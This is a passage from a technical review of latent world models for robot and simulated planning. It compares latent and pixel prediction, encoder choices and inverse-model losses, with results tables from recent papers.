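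Lu and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the cube. In their tests, wrong predictions caused more bad choices than the latent score did for every pair of model and task. The two studies used different candidates and measures. The other study used a correlation, which describes the ranking of the whole set, while Lu and colleagues checked only whether the top choice was nearly the best available.

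In TwoRoom the problem is clear at long range. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, encoded images of known positions with a reproduction of LeWM and compared the latent distances with the real ones:

| Real distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

When the goal is more than about 60 units away, the latent distance barely changes with further distance, and beyond about 120 units it falls slightly, so moving away from a distant goal can improve the score. The forward model was accurate enough to be useful at this range. After 75 environment steps, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. Even so, the planner's success rate fell from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away.

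Singh replaced the score and left the model unchanged. A linear readout recovered the dot's position from the latent state almost perfectly. Using the distance between these positions as the score raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%, and using a small network trained to predict how many steps separate two recorded frames raised it to 98%. Straight-line distance ignores the wall, but this network's estimates were on average 24% higher for positions with the wall between them than for positions equally far apart on the same side.

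The learned score worked less well with a less accurate forward model. With the weights released by LeWM's developers, success on the distant goals was 14% with the original score, 70% with decoded positions and 34% with the step-counting network. The network was first trained on encodings of real frames, and its error was 74% higher on predicted encodings. Adding those to its training reduced the increase to 11%, and the 34% success rate was measured after this change. With the more accurate reproduction, the increase had been only 3%.

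Singh also concludes that models with better one-step predictions were worse at reaching distant goals, but the figures do not support such a simple relationship. Singh reports one-step errors for three of the four models: 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12. With the original score, these models reached 80%, 14% and 26% of the distant goals, respectively. The least accurate model did best, but the one with the middle error did worst. The models also differed in how many past frames they used and how they represented actions, and each was trained only once.

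Another approach is to change the latent space during training so that it reflects which states the agent can reach within a given number of steps. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with RC-aux, an addition to LeWM's training. A small network predicts from two latent states and a number of steps $h$ whether the agent can get from the first state to the second within $h$ steps. If a recording reaches the second state eight steps after the first, the correct answer is yes for $h = 10$ and no for $h = 5$. The planner can then lower the cost of a rollout that passes through a state from which the goal appears reachable in the remaining steps. RC-aux also trains the forward model on multi-step rollouts.

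On Wall, success rose from 52.8% for LeWM to 83.6%. Li and colleagues report gains in four of five matched comparisons. The exception was PushT, where success was already high. These results reflect both the rollout training and the reachability network. The labels are also imperfect, because a recording may take a long route between two states that are only a few steps apart.

Scoring only the end of a rollout ignores the predicted path leading to it. *Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that plans with similar predicted endpoints can turn out differently when executed. It added a learned cost for the whole predicted path, trained to prefer expert trajectories to altered ones and to the planner's own failed attempts. The success rate rose by 3 points on PushT, 14 on the cube task and 7 on both Reacher and TwoRoom. Part of the advantage over LeWM may come from the failed attempts,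 which supply simulator information that LeWM lacks.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, call a latent space aligned if the latent cost puts every pair of plans in the same order as their real costs. They derive a condition under which a pair is certain to be in the right order. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the error at the end of a rollout is at most $\epsilon$. Then

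$$\mu\, c_{\text{real}} - \epsilon \;\le\; c_{\text{latent}} \;\le\; L\, c_{\text{real}} + \epsilon$$

Plan $i$ is therefore certain to rank ahead of plan $j$ if $\mu c_j > L c_i + 2\epsilon$, where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their real costs. With $\mu = 1$, $L = 1.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a plan with a real cost of 1 is certain to rank ahead only of plans with a real cost above 1.7. Perfect prediction would lower this threshold only to 1.5, because the encoder's distortion would remain.

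To measure alignment, Wang and colleagues drew 64 random plans for each of 30 start-goal pairs and calculated the rank correlation between latent and real costs. They also trained versions of LeWM with two extra losses, an inverse-model loss and a goal-action loss. The goal-action loss trains a small network to predict the next recorded action from the current and goal latent states. The table gives the results on PushT after one pass through the training data.

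| Version of LeWM | Rank correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty against collapse | 0.03 | 2.0% |
| Standard | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With the inverse-model loss | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With both extra losses | 0.41 | 92.7% |

Linear readouts recovered the state and the actions about equally well from the last three versions, so that information does not explain their differences in success. The rank correlation explains some of the differences, but not the 29-point gap between the last two versions, whose correlations are almost equal. A correlation over random plans may not show how well a version ranks the similar candidates that CEM compares late in the search. Among the 30 elites of the final round, the correlation was close to zero for every version.

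Each result comes from a single training run, and the gap on PushT was mostly due to training speed. After ten passes through the data, the version with both losses reached 98.7%, compared with 96% in LeWM's published results.

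## Experiments on predicting latent states instead of pixels

Nearly all the forward models in the experiments so far predict latent states. A forward model can instead predict the next camera image, which a person can inspect and which doesn't require an encoder that might lose information. Many developers of latent models argue that predicting pixels makes planning harder. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* attributes the strongest version of this view to LeCun, who holds that reconstructing images is never the right objective because it wastes capacity on details such as lighting. Artificial tests with unpredictable noise provide good evidence for latent prediction. Results on robots and standard benchmarks are harder to interpret because the competing systems usually differ in many ways besides what they predict.

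### Why latent prediction might help

Latent states vary widely in size, and many are not small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while a latent state contains 192 in LeWM and 75,264 in DINO-WM, which describes each of 196 image patches with 384 numbers. A model with fewer numbers to predict has fewer to get wrong and may need less data. This cannot explain the results of V-JEPA 2-AC, which uses 360,448 numbers for an image that contains 196,608.

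Latent prediction can also leave out detail that no model could predict, such as sensor noise or leaves moving in the wind. A pixel model has to predict this detail too, and the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests this with artificial observations made of two useful numbers and 100 random ones that change independently at every step. It trains one encoder to reconstruct the observation, another through prediction over time, and a third with both objectives. It then freezes each encoder and trains a forward model and a readout of the useful numbers on the encoder's latent states.

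With a latent state of 100 numbers, the encoder trained only on prediction reconstructed the observation very poorly, but its errors in recovering the useful numbers and in predicting the next latent state were about a hundred times lower than those of the reconstruction encoder. All 102 numbers vary by about the same amount, so leaving out a useful one raises reconstruction error no more than leaving out a random one. In this test, reconstruction did harm only when it was the sole objective. The encoder trained on both objectives reconstructed nearly as well as the pure reconstruction encoder, and its next-latent error was almost 50 times lower.

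The remaining argument for latent prediction is that it takes less computation. *Grounded World Model* (2026) compares it with a video model, using the same twelve candidate plans and scoring method for both. The video model has to generate a video for every candidate, and a vision encoder then has to process that video before the planner can score it. The latent model needs one pass through its predictor. A planner with limited time can therefore try more plans in latent space. Earlier experiments showed that this helps when the search lacks good candidates but can do harm when the model overrates some of them.

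### Latent models with and without reconstruction

Latent-state and pixel prediction overlap. Some latent models learn their states by reconstructing images, and many video generators predict in a compressed space.

| System | How the encoder learns | What the forward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet, Dreamer | By reconstructing images, together with the forward model | Latent states |
| DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC | From large image or video collections, then frozen | Latent states |
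| LeWM | By latent prediction, with a penalty against collapse | Latent states |
| Cosmos, IRASim (video generators) | By reconstructing images, then frozen | Compressed images |
| DriftWorld (video generator) | No separate encoder | Pixels |

PlaNet and Dreamer need the decoder only during training, so their rollouts already take little compute. Comparing LeWM with Dreamer therefore tests how the encoder should learn, and comparing it with DriftWorld also tests what the forward model should predict.

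Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) reports that versions of Dreamer without reconstruction consistently did worse on challenging benchmarks until the lab's own version, Dreamer-CDP, closed the gap by using JEPA-style prediction. This is evidence that reconstruction can be replaced, but also that it provided something earlier alternatives lacked.

### Latent size and planning regret

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, relate a JEPA's training error to the quality of its plans. For each action $a$, they make a matrix that records how often each present observation occurs together with each next observation. They then rescale it to account for how common each observation is. Training a JEPA with $k$ latent dimensions amounts to approximating this matrix with one of rank at most $k$. With unlimited data, the lowest possible training risk is

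$$R(a) = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i(a)^2$$

The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure the strength of the independent patterns that link current observations to the next ones. If they are 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, a model with two latent dimensions has a risk of $0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.10$, and a third dimension lowers it to 0.01.

The regret of a plan is the probability that the best plan would reach the goal, minus the probability that the chosen plan will. For plans of $T$ steps, Cui and colleagues prove that the average regret is at most

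$$2\,T\,c\,\sqrt{\max_a R(a)}$$

where $c$ depends on how unevenly the observations are distributed. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, and halving it requires a quarter of the risk.

A larger latent state preserves more patterns, which lowers the risk when data are unlimited. Limited data add a sampling error, which typically grows with the latent size $k$ because the encoder and forward model have more to learn. Pixel prediction is the extreme case. Its encoder leaves the image unchanged, so it loses no information but has the largest sampling error.

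The formula also implies that leaving out noise does not raise the risk. Detail that is redrawn at random at every step, independently of the state and action, contributes only singular values of zero.

The multi-step bounds are of little use as numerical guarantees. They assume deterministic transitions, for which every non-zero singular value equals 1. Losing a single pattern therefore raises the risk to at least 1 and the bound to at least $2T$, even though the quantity being bounded is a difference between two probabilities and can never exceed 1. The version for limited data also adds a constant of at least 1 that neither more data nor a different latent size can reduce. The theory explains why an intermediate latent size might be best, but it cannot identify that size or prove that latent prediction beats pixel prediction on a given task.

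Cui and colleagues also tested whether a standard latent state leaves out useful information. On PushT, they gave DINO-WM features from two layers of its network instead of one. At a horizon of 25 steps, adding layer 3 to layer 12 raised success from 64.0% to 77.3%. Using layer 12 twice, which makes the latent state larger without adding information, gave 68.0%. At 75 steps, adding layer 6 raised success from 6.7% to 14.0%, while using layer 12 twice gave 8.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the information in the added layer rather than the larger latent state.

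### A point mass with random distractors

To compare the two prediction targets directly, Cui and colleagues built a simulation in which a point moves in two dimensions and each action sets its acceleration. The model observes features of the point's position and velocity, further nonlinear features of the same state, and random numbers unrelated to the state or action. Two versions of the model use the same encoder and recurrent forward model to predict three steps ahead. One is trained to match the latent state of the future observation, and the other decodes its prediction and is trained to match the observation itself. A CEM planner, replanning after every action, then has to bring the point within 0.08 units of a goal.

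The experiment varied the distance to the goal and the weight of the random numbers in the reconstruction loss. On short, easy tasks, the two versions did about equally well. The latent version's advantage grew with both the distance and the weight, and was largest for goals that required about 25 decisions.

This is the cleanest comparison of the two targets because neither model uses a pretrained encoder and both use the same kind of planner. However, the latent planner measures distance to the goal in latent space, while the other planner measures it in observation space, where random numbers can affect the score. Some of the latent planner's advantage may therefore come from scoring plans better, not from predicting better. The noise setting also favours the latent model by design, because a higher weight makes only the pixel-style model spend more of its training on numbers it cannot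 predict.

Cui and colleagues attribute the larger gap on distant goals to accumulating prediction errors. But the planner replans from a new observation after every action, so a prediction error does not pass directly from one decision to the next. A distant goal also gives the planner more chances to choose a bad action.

### V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos on a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* reports the best-known comparison on a real robot. V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos, a video generator, each controlled a Franka arm in a laboratory that did not appear in the training data. Both systems received goal images, planned with ten rounds of CEM on the same type of GPU, and scored plans by distance to the goal in their own latent space. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

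| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 50% |
| Candidates per round | 80 | 800 |
| Planning time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

Planning the 18 actions of a pick-and-place attempt takes more than an hour with Cosmos and less than five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos took about 0.3 seconds per candidate and V-JEPA 2-AC about 0.002, a 150-fold difference that is large enough to matter whatever its cause.

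The success rates are weaker evidence about the effect of prediction space. V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many candidates, so some of its advantage may come from a more thorough search. That effect could be small, since each search chose only one action, but the trial did not measure it. The models also differ in size and training. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 20 million hours of video, while V-JEPA 2-AC combines an encoder of about 1 billion parameters with a forward model of about 300 million. If size and data were decisive, Cosmos should have had the higher success rates. However, this was the first reported use of Cosmos for robot control, and the developers of V-JEPA 2-AC adapted it for the task.

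Cosmos is also a latent diffusion model, so it generates a compressed video, by removing noise over many passes, rather than predicting pixels directly. Those passes may explain much of its planning time. DriftWorld generates pixels in a single pass, which shows that predicting images does not have to make rollouts slow.

The planning horizon was a single step, so compounding error did not affect the result. The trial compares how well the two systems predict and score the outcome of one action. It does not test whether latent rollouts drift less than video rollouts.

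### DINO-WM and the choice of encoder

Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with DreamerV3 and IRIS, which both learn their latent states by reconstructing images. DreamerV3 is a recent version of Dreamer, and IRIS turns each image into a short sequence of discrete symbols and predicts those. All the models learned from the same recordings without rewards and planned toward goal images. The table also includes versions of DINO-WM with other pretrained encoders. Success rates come from 50 episodes per task.

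| Model | Maze | Wall | Reacher | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| DINO-WM with ResNet (image classification) | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| DINO-WM with R3M (videos of people handling objects) | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| DINO-WM with one DINOv2 vector per image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| DINO-WM with DINOv2 patches | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |

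DINO-WM did far better than DreamerV3 on PushT and slightly worse on the two navigation tasks. This comparison confounds the absence of reconstruction with pretraining, because DINOv2 was trained on a large image collection and DreamerV3 only on recordings of the task. DreamerV3 also had to train without the rewards it normally uses. TD-MPC2 failed every episode because it had neither rewards nor a decoder to learn from.

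Every model in the table predicts latent states, yet success on PushT ranges from 20% to 90%, so the encoder matters at least as much as the decision to avoid pixels. The last two rows use the same pretrained network, and the version with 196 times as many numbers in its latent state did much better, which counts against the simple argument that fewer dimensions make planning easier. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a single vector loses the spatial detail needed for manipulation.

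DINO-WM also tested reconstruction with the encoder held fixed. Its decoder normally only displays predictions and does not affect the forward model. When the reconstruction error also trained the forward model, success on PushT fell from 92% to 80%. Both versions had the same pretraining, model size and search budget, so the result bears directly on the choice of training loss. However, if both figures come from the usual 50 episodes, the difference is only six episodes and could be due to chance.

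Zhou and colleagues used AVDC, a diffusion model, for a comparison with direct image generation. They changed it to predict the next image from the current image and an action, then gave it recorded actions on PushT. Its predictions diverged from the recorded images over long rollouts. They judged the predictions too inaccurate for planning, but illustrated this with example images rather than success rates.

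Image quality can be compared on a common scale by decoding the latent predictions into images and measuring how much each model's images differ from the real ones. On PushT, this perceptual error was 0.007 for DINO-WM and 0.046 for AVDC. With R3M as its encoder, DINO-WM's error was 0.045, almost the same as AVDC's, so predicting latent states was not enough to predict future images accurately.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) isolates the effect of the encoder more carefully by freezing several video encoders, training an identical forward model on each, and planning with these models on Meta-World. Planning almost always succeeded with the two V-JEPA encoders, which learned by predicting latent states, but failed in most episodes with VideoMAEv2, which learned to reconstruct pixels. When images were corrupted or partly hidden, planning succeeded in 83 of 180 episodes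 with V-JEPA 2.1 and in one with VideoMAEv2.

VideoPrism, trained with a contrastive method that matches related inputs, also did poorly, with 12 successes out of 180, so reconstruction cannot be the only cause of failure. The frozen encoders come from separate projects with their own training data, so the experiment controls for the forward model but not the pretraining.

### What a latent state can leave out

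Collapse, as in Hu and Xu's state-predicting model, is the extreme case of lost information, but a latent state that has not collapsed may still omit details needed for the task.

An encoder trained on predictability is most likely to drop details it cannot predict, and some of those may be decisive for the task. Suppose a person occasionally moves a cup that the robot is supposed to grasp. The cup's next position may be as hard to predict as noise, but the robot still has to know where the cup is now. Under Cui and colleagues' theory, dropping a detail is harmless only if it has no predictive link to the future. The cup's current position does help predict its future position, because the cup usually stays where it is, but a small latent state may still leave it out in favour of stronger patterns.

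Predicting pixels does not guarantee that a model will preserve small objects either. An object of 8 by 8 pixels covers 0.13% of a 224-by-224 image, so a model can leave it out with little effect on the average error. Reconstruction can still help show what a latent state has lost. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends using reconstruction quality for this purpose, though it agrees that exact reconstruction should not be the final aim.

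Latent states can also have an unfavourable distribution without collapsing. In *QQWorld*, Yu, Hu and Xu (2026) found that 31.5% of LeWM's latent states lay in an outer region that would contain 10% under the distribution its penalty is meant to produce. That penalty exerts almost no pull on points far from the rest. Yu and colleagues replaced it with one that pulls harder on more distant points, which reduced the share to 12.3% and raised average success over four tasks. They suggest that extreme latent values may be harmful because they lead the forward model into regions with little training data, which makes rollout errors grow faster.

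### Error growth when the goal changes

Testing directly whether latent rollouts drift less than pixel rollouts requires comparing their errors, but latent errors have no common scale, even between two latent models. In TwoRoom, LeWM had a squared error of 0.51 after 25 environment steps, while the Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM), which has the same basic architecture but uses an inverse-model loss, had an error of 0.00075. LeWM's error was almost 700 times as high, yet it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 100% for SMWM.

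*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) compared each model's error on new tasks with its error on a familiar one. The models were trained on recordings of four tasks and tested on eight variants with new goals. Each position and action in the variants was familiar from training, but many combinations were rare. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent from PushT has to move around the block instead of pushing it.

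The table shows the squared error after 25 environment steps as a multiple of the error on the original task. LeWM, SMWM and DINO-WM are JEPAs, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. Stack-T and Extract-Peg involve contact with objects, and Cube-Hop involves free movement.

| Variant | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-T | 5.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
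| Extract-Peg | 4.1 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Cube-Hop | 21.9 | 103.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The image generators often deteriorated less, which counts against the claim that latent prediction is generally more robust. But DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder, stayed close to them. LeWM and SMWM, whose encoders were trained only on recordings of the original task, deteriorated most. The encoder's training data may therefore be a cause, alongside the prediction space.

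Nam and colleagues warn against using these ratios to rank the two families, because most of an image may be unchanging background, which keeps the average pixel error stable even when a block is in the wrong place. A model that already predicts badly on the original task also has less room to get worse.

Success rates are easier to compare, because all the models used the same CEM settings:

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
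|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 85% | 85% | 74% | 43% | 5% |
| Avoid-T | 27% | 85% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Stack-T | 46% | 32% | 41% | 19% | 4% |
| Insert-Peg | 27% | 70% | 35% | 63% | 2% |
| Extract-Peg | 6% | 24% | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Cube | 31% | 73% | 60% | 31% | 11% |
| Cube-Hop | 7% | 75% | 89% | 49% | 6% |

Error growth relative to a model's own baseline is a poor predictor of which model plans best. IRASim's error grew least, but the model was of little use for planning even on the original PushT task. SMWM's error on Cube-Hop grew about a hundredfold, while its success rate hardly changed.

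With the same search budget, the latent models clearly beat the image generators on PushT. DriftWorld, however, did much better than LeWM and DINO-WM on Insert-Peg, where an arm has to place a peg, and matched LeWM on the cube task. Using equal search settings removes one confound from the V-JEPA 2-AC trial, but the models still differ in size, training and pretraining. The planner also scored the generators' plans by distance between images, which may be a poor measure of progress when a small object has to reach an exact position.

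Nam and colleagues also trained forward models on the true positions and angles, which removes the encoder. On Avoid-T, these models succeeded in 99–100% of episodes, so the training data did not make the failures of LeWM and DINO-WM there inevitable. On Stack-T, success fell from 89–93% on the original task to 54–71%, and the squared error after 25 environment steps grew by a factor of 22 to 159. Contact under new goals was therefore difficult even without images or learned latent states.

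Part of the difficulty may come from the expert recordings. When the agent in PushT is far from the block, the expert nearly always moves it towards the block. A model can then predict the next state well by assuming this movement, without relying much on the action it receives. To test for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others from a set of nine, and measured how much LeWM's internal representation changed. It changed less in regions where the goal strongly constrained the expert's behaviour. If a planner proposes a different action in those regions, the model may still predict the result of the expert's usual action.

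## Experiments on adding an inverse-model loss

If a forward model's predictions barely depend on the action, all candidate plans appear to end in nearly the same place, and the planner has little basis for choosing one. This can happen even when prediction error is low, because an encoder that drops the effects of actions also makes the next latent state easier to predict. An inverse-model loss trains the encoder to keep information about these effects. It has produced very large planning gains where LeWM's latent states contained almost none of this information, and smaller, less consistent gains elsewhere.

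### How the loss changes the encoder

During training, researchers add the inverse model's squared error in recovering the recorded action to the prediction loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = \|f(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{inv}(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2$$

The gradient of the second term flows back through the inverse model into both latent states, and from there into the encoder. It doesn't reach the forward model, so the term affects that model only by changing its inputs and targets. In most versions, researchers discard the inverse model after training, so planning works as before.

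Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, prove that this loss penalises a mistake that the prediction loss can miss. Suppose that a push of −1 moves a block left, a push of +1 moves it right, and the encoder gives both outcomes the same latent state. The forward model can predict that state perfectly for either push. The inverse model, however, receives identical inputs in both cases. If the pushes are equally common, its best answer is 0, with an average squared error of 1. In general, if actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ consist of $d$ numbers each and occur with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the error per number is at least

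$$\frac{p(1-p)}{d}\,\|a_1 - a_2\|^2$$

The error can fall below this only if the encoder gives the two outcomes different latent states.

The inverse-model loss predates current world models. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, trace it to Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues, who used it in 2016 to learn visual features for robot manipulation, and to Deepak Pathak and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to learn the features used to compute a curiosity reward. Sobal and colleagues included it in PLDM in 2025.

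In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) use simple images to show which information the encoder keeps. When the action moved a single dot, two of the 64 latent directions held nearly all the variation and mapped the dot's positions. With a second dot that moved at random, the number of directions stayed at two, so the encoder had dropped that dot. Without the inverse-model loss, every image had the same latent state. In another test, a triangle moved and turned, but the recorded actions covered only its movement. A decoder trained afterwards drew a blurred blob in the right place. When the actions also controlled rotation, it drew a sharp triangle.

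### Small objects that actions rarely move

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relative improvement. In the tasks of its SLIM benchmark, a small disc has to move to a coloured zone or push one of several small objects into it. The table compares LeWM with and without an inverse-model loss, using 300 trials per task from three training runs. It also includes a policy that moves in one fixed direction, chosen in hindsight for each task, and a scripted controller that reads the true state.

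| Task | LeWM | LeWM with inverse-model loss | Fixed direction | Scripted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the zone | 0.7% | 99.0% | 12% | 100% |
| Push in a straight line | 0% | 24.3% | 20% | 100% |
| Push and steer | 0.3% | 15.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Long diagonal push | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Average | 0.3% | 34.8% | 8% | 82% |

Navigation accounts for most of the increase in the average. On straight pushes, the planner did little better than the fixed direction, which doesn't depend on the goal. The steered pushes are better evidence that the planner can move objects towards a goal, but it failed in five out of six of them.

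Without the inverse-model loss, LeWM's latent states contained almost no usable information about the scene. A small network trained to predict the disc's position from them was off by 163 pixels in a scene 512 pixels wide, about the same as always guessing the average position. Adding the loss reduced this error to 8.5 pixels. It also reduced the error for the objects' positions from 168 to 15 pixels, which is more surprising because an action carries little information about an object that the disc doesn't touch. The loss also made candidate plans easier to tell apart, raising the standard deviation of their predicted costs from 0.1% to 14% of the average.

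Strohm and colleagues trace the problem to actions changing so little of the image. Random actions changed 0.35% of the image per model step in SLIM, so an encoder could leave out the disc and the objects without raising the prediction loss much. Doubling the objects' radius hardly changed this share, because the disc still rarely hit them, and LeWM still failed every trial. Lighter objects and a larger, faster disc raised the share to 1.65%. LeWM's success rate without the inverse-model loss then rose to 53.0%, close to the 59.5% it reached with the loss.

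However, the share of the image that changes does not fully determine success. LeWM succeeded in only 10% of trials in an intermediate version of SLIM, where 1.10% of the image changed, but it succeeds in 98% of trials in PushT, where only 0.57% changes.

To find out which part of the training helped, Strohm and colleagues divided the loss into two terms. In the encoder term, the inverse model recovers the action from two real latent states, as above. In the predictor term, the same inverse model recovers the action from the current latent state and the forward model's prediction of the next one. The table gives success on SLIM in 400 trials, with one training run per version.

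| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.0% |
| Predictor term only | 1.0% |
| Encoder term only | 29.0% |
| Both terms | 36.8% |
| Both terms, with actions shuffled between transitions | 0.3% |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder, no inverse-model loss | 4.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder, both terms | 16.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the encoder term. The predictor term adds to it but has almost no effect alone. Shuffling the actions keeps the extra network and computation but removes the link between each action and its own transition, so the gain must come from that link. The loss helps less with the frozen encoder, where it can train only a thin layer that compresses the encoder's output.

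On PushT, success at the usual horizon of five model steps was 98% without the inverse-model loss and 97% with it. At ten steps, twice the horizon used in training, the loss raised success from 53% to 83%. The planner executed each plan in full before observing again, so at ten steps it relied on its predictions for 50 environment steps. At 15 model steps, success was 4% with or without the loss.

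### The same task in many appearances

Action effects can also be a small part of what varies when the scenes look different. Shi and colleagues rendered fixed sets of recorded trajectories either in one visual style or in many, with a single style for each trajectory. They added the inverse-model loss to LeWM and kept LeWM's penalty against collapse. Each figure in the table is an average over three trained models.

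| Task | One style: without → with the loss | Many styles: without → with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 72.2% → 87.5% | 9.1% → 77.2% |
| TwoRoom | 88.5% → 91.1% | 53.2% → 97.3% |
| OGBench-Cube | 60.9% → 71.1% | 60.7% → 75.4% |
| Reacher | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

On PushT and TwoRoom, the loss helped far more with many visual styles than with one, although the physical movements in the data were the same. On the cube task, it helped about as much with one style as with many, so visual variety is not the only source of the gain.

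The controls agree with those of Strohm and colleagues. In a matched test on PushT with 24 styles, success was 75.5% with the full loss, 21.1% when the gradient could not reach the encoder, and 9.4% with shuffled actions. The encoder did not learn to ignore style completely, since success on styles absent from the training data was only 13.4% with the loss, compared with 4.2% without it.

### Action recovery as a test of a trained model

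An inverse model can also be used to test a world model without changing it. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) freezes a trained world model, encodes recorded transitions and trains a new inverse model on them. If the inverse model's error is low, the latent states contain enough information to identify which action the agent took.

On OGBench-Cube, this error correlated more strongly with planning success than prediction loss did (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.50, with both measures signed so that higher is better). The test takes three to five seconds per model once the transitions are encoded, while running the planner takes minutes for LeWM and more than an hour for DINO-WM.

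Chen and colleagues also used the test to choose between pairs of models. A score that combined action recovery with a measure described below picked the better planner in 83% of pairs, and in 99% of pairs whose success differed by more than five points. They had fitted the score's one adjustable weight on the same task and pool of candidates. With a weight fitted only on LeWM-style models, the score was 69% accurate when comparing those models with DINO-WM. Refitting the weight on the mixed pool raised this to 90%, but lowered the accuracy for pairs of DINO-WM models, of which there were only 40, from 70% to 33%.

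Other results show that action recovery does not fully predict planning success. Wang and colleagues' versions of LeWM on PushT, described earlier, had very different success rates even when a linear readout recovered actions from them about equally well. Strohm and colleagues measured how much the forward model's prediction changes with the action, relative to how far the prediction moves from the current state. Among 28 trained models, all those with a ratio below about 0.05 failed at planning, while those above it succeeded in anywhere from 1% to 83% of trials. This ratio can therefore identify models that are useless for planning, but it does not reliably rank the others.

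### An action code that works only inside the model

Actions may be easy to recover from a model's predictions even when they are hard to recover from real transitions. The forward model receives the action as an input, so it can copy the action into its output without learning what the action does. Suppose it writes the action into two latent coordinates that the encoder hardly uses. An inverse model trained on predictions can recover every action from those two coordinates, but it fails on real transitions, where those coordinates contain no information about the action.

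To detect such a code, Chen and colleagues train one inverse model on real transitions and another on predicted ones, then test each on both kinds. A code shows up as a low error on predictions that rises sharply on real transitions. (The measure they combined with action recovery in the pairwise comparisons is the relative change in error when the inverse model trained on real transitions is applied to predictions.)

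They also trained versions of LeWM with an inverse-model loss on real transitions, on predicted transitions, or on both. The table gives the results on OGBench-Cube. They measured the errors with new inverse models trained after the world models were finished.

| Inverse-model loss on | Error on real transitions | Error on predicted transitions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.37 | 0.37 | 74% |
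| Real transitions | 0.16 | 0.15 | 84% |
| Predicted transitions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 78% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.09 | 84% |

Training on predicted transitions alone made actions much easier to recover from predictions but hardly changed how well they could be recovered from real transitions. It also improved success less, but the six-point difference between 84% and 78% is weak evidence because Chen and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. On TwoRoom and PushT, training on predicted transitions worked at least as well as training on real ones, although it produced the same kind of code. The code is therefore a sign that the model has not learned what actions do from the loss, but these experiments don't show that the code itself harms planning.

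Strohm and colleagues guarded against such a code by using one inverse model for both terms, so that any feature it uses in predictions must also work on real transitions. Chen and colleagues trained a separate inverse model for each term. This difference may explain why adding the predictor term helped on SLIM and made no difference on the cube task, but the two studies also differ in many other ways.

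ACID (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) uses an inverse model during planning. For each imagined transition, it checks whether the inverse model can recover the action that the planner gave the forward model, and it uses the agreement to help choose a plan. The check could catch predictions that do not match their actions, but a false prediction could pass if it contains an action code that the inverse model can decode. The check also cannot restore information that the encoder has already dropped, as LeWM's encoder did on SLIM.

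### Using the loss as the only guard against collapse

An inverse model cannot infer the action if the encoder has collapsed. Several groups have therefore removed LeWM's penalty on the distribution of latent states and relied on the inverse-model loss to prevent collapse.

Ivashkov and colleagues use the squared error given above. Their model, SMWM, roughly matched LeWM on TwoRoom, Reacher and PushT, and reached 84% on OGBench-Cube, compared with 59% for LeWM. The weight $\lambda$ needed tuning for each task, and the chosen values ranged from 0.1 on TwoRoom to 30 on PushT. The Reacher model collapsed when $\lambda$ was 0.1.

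The squared error only partly protects against collapse, because a collapsed model can still predict the average action, which gives a loss equal to the variance of the actions. If many actions lead to similar images, even a good encoder can't do much better, while shrinking the latent states always lowers the prediction loss. Boylan and Hokamp suggest that this happens on Reacher, where many movements of the two-joint arm can end in nearly the same pose.

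They replace the squared error with a contrastive loss. The inverse model still outputs an action $\hat a_i$ for each transition $i$, but the loss measures how well this output picks out the correct action from all $N$ actions in the training batch:

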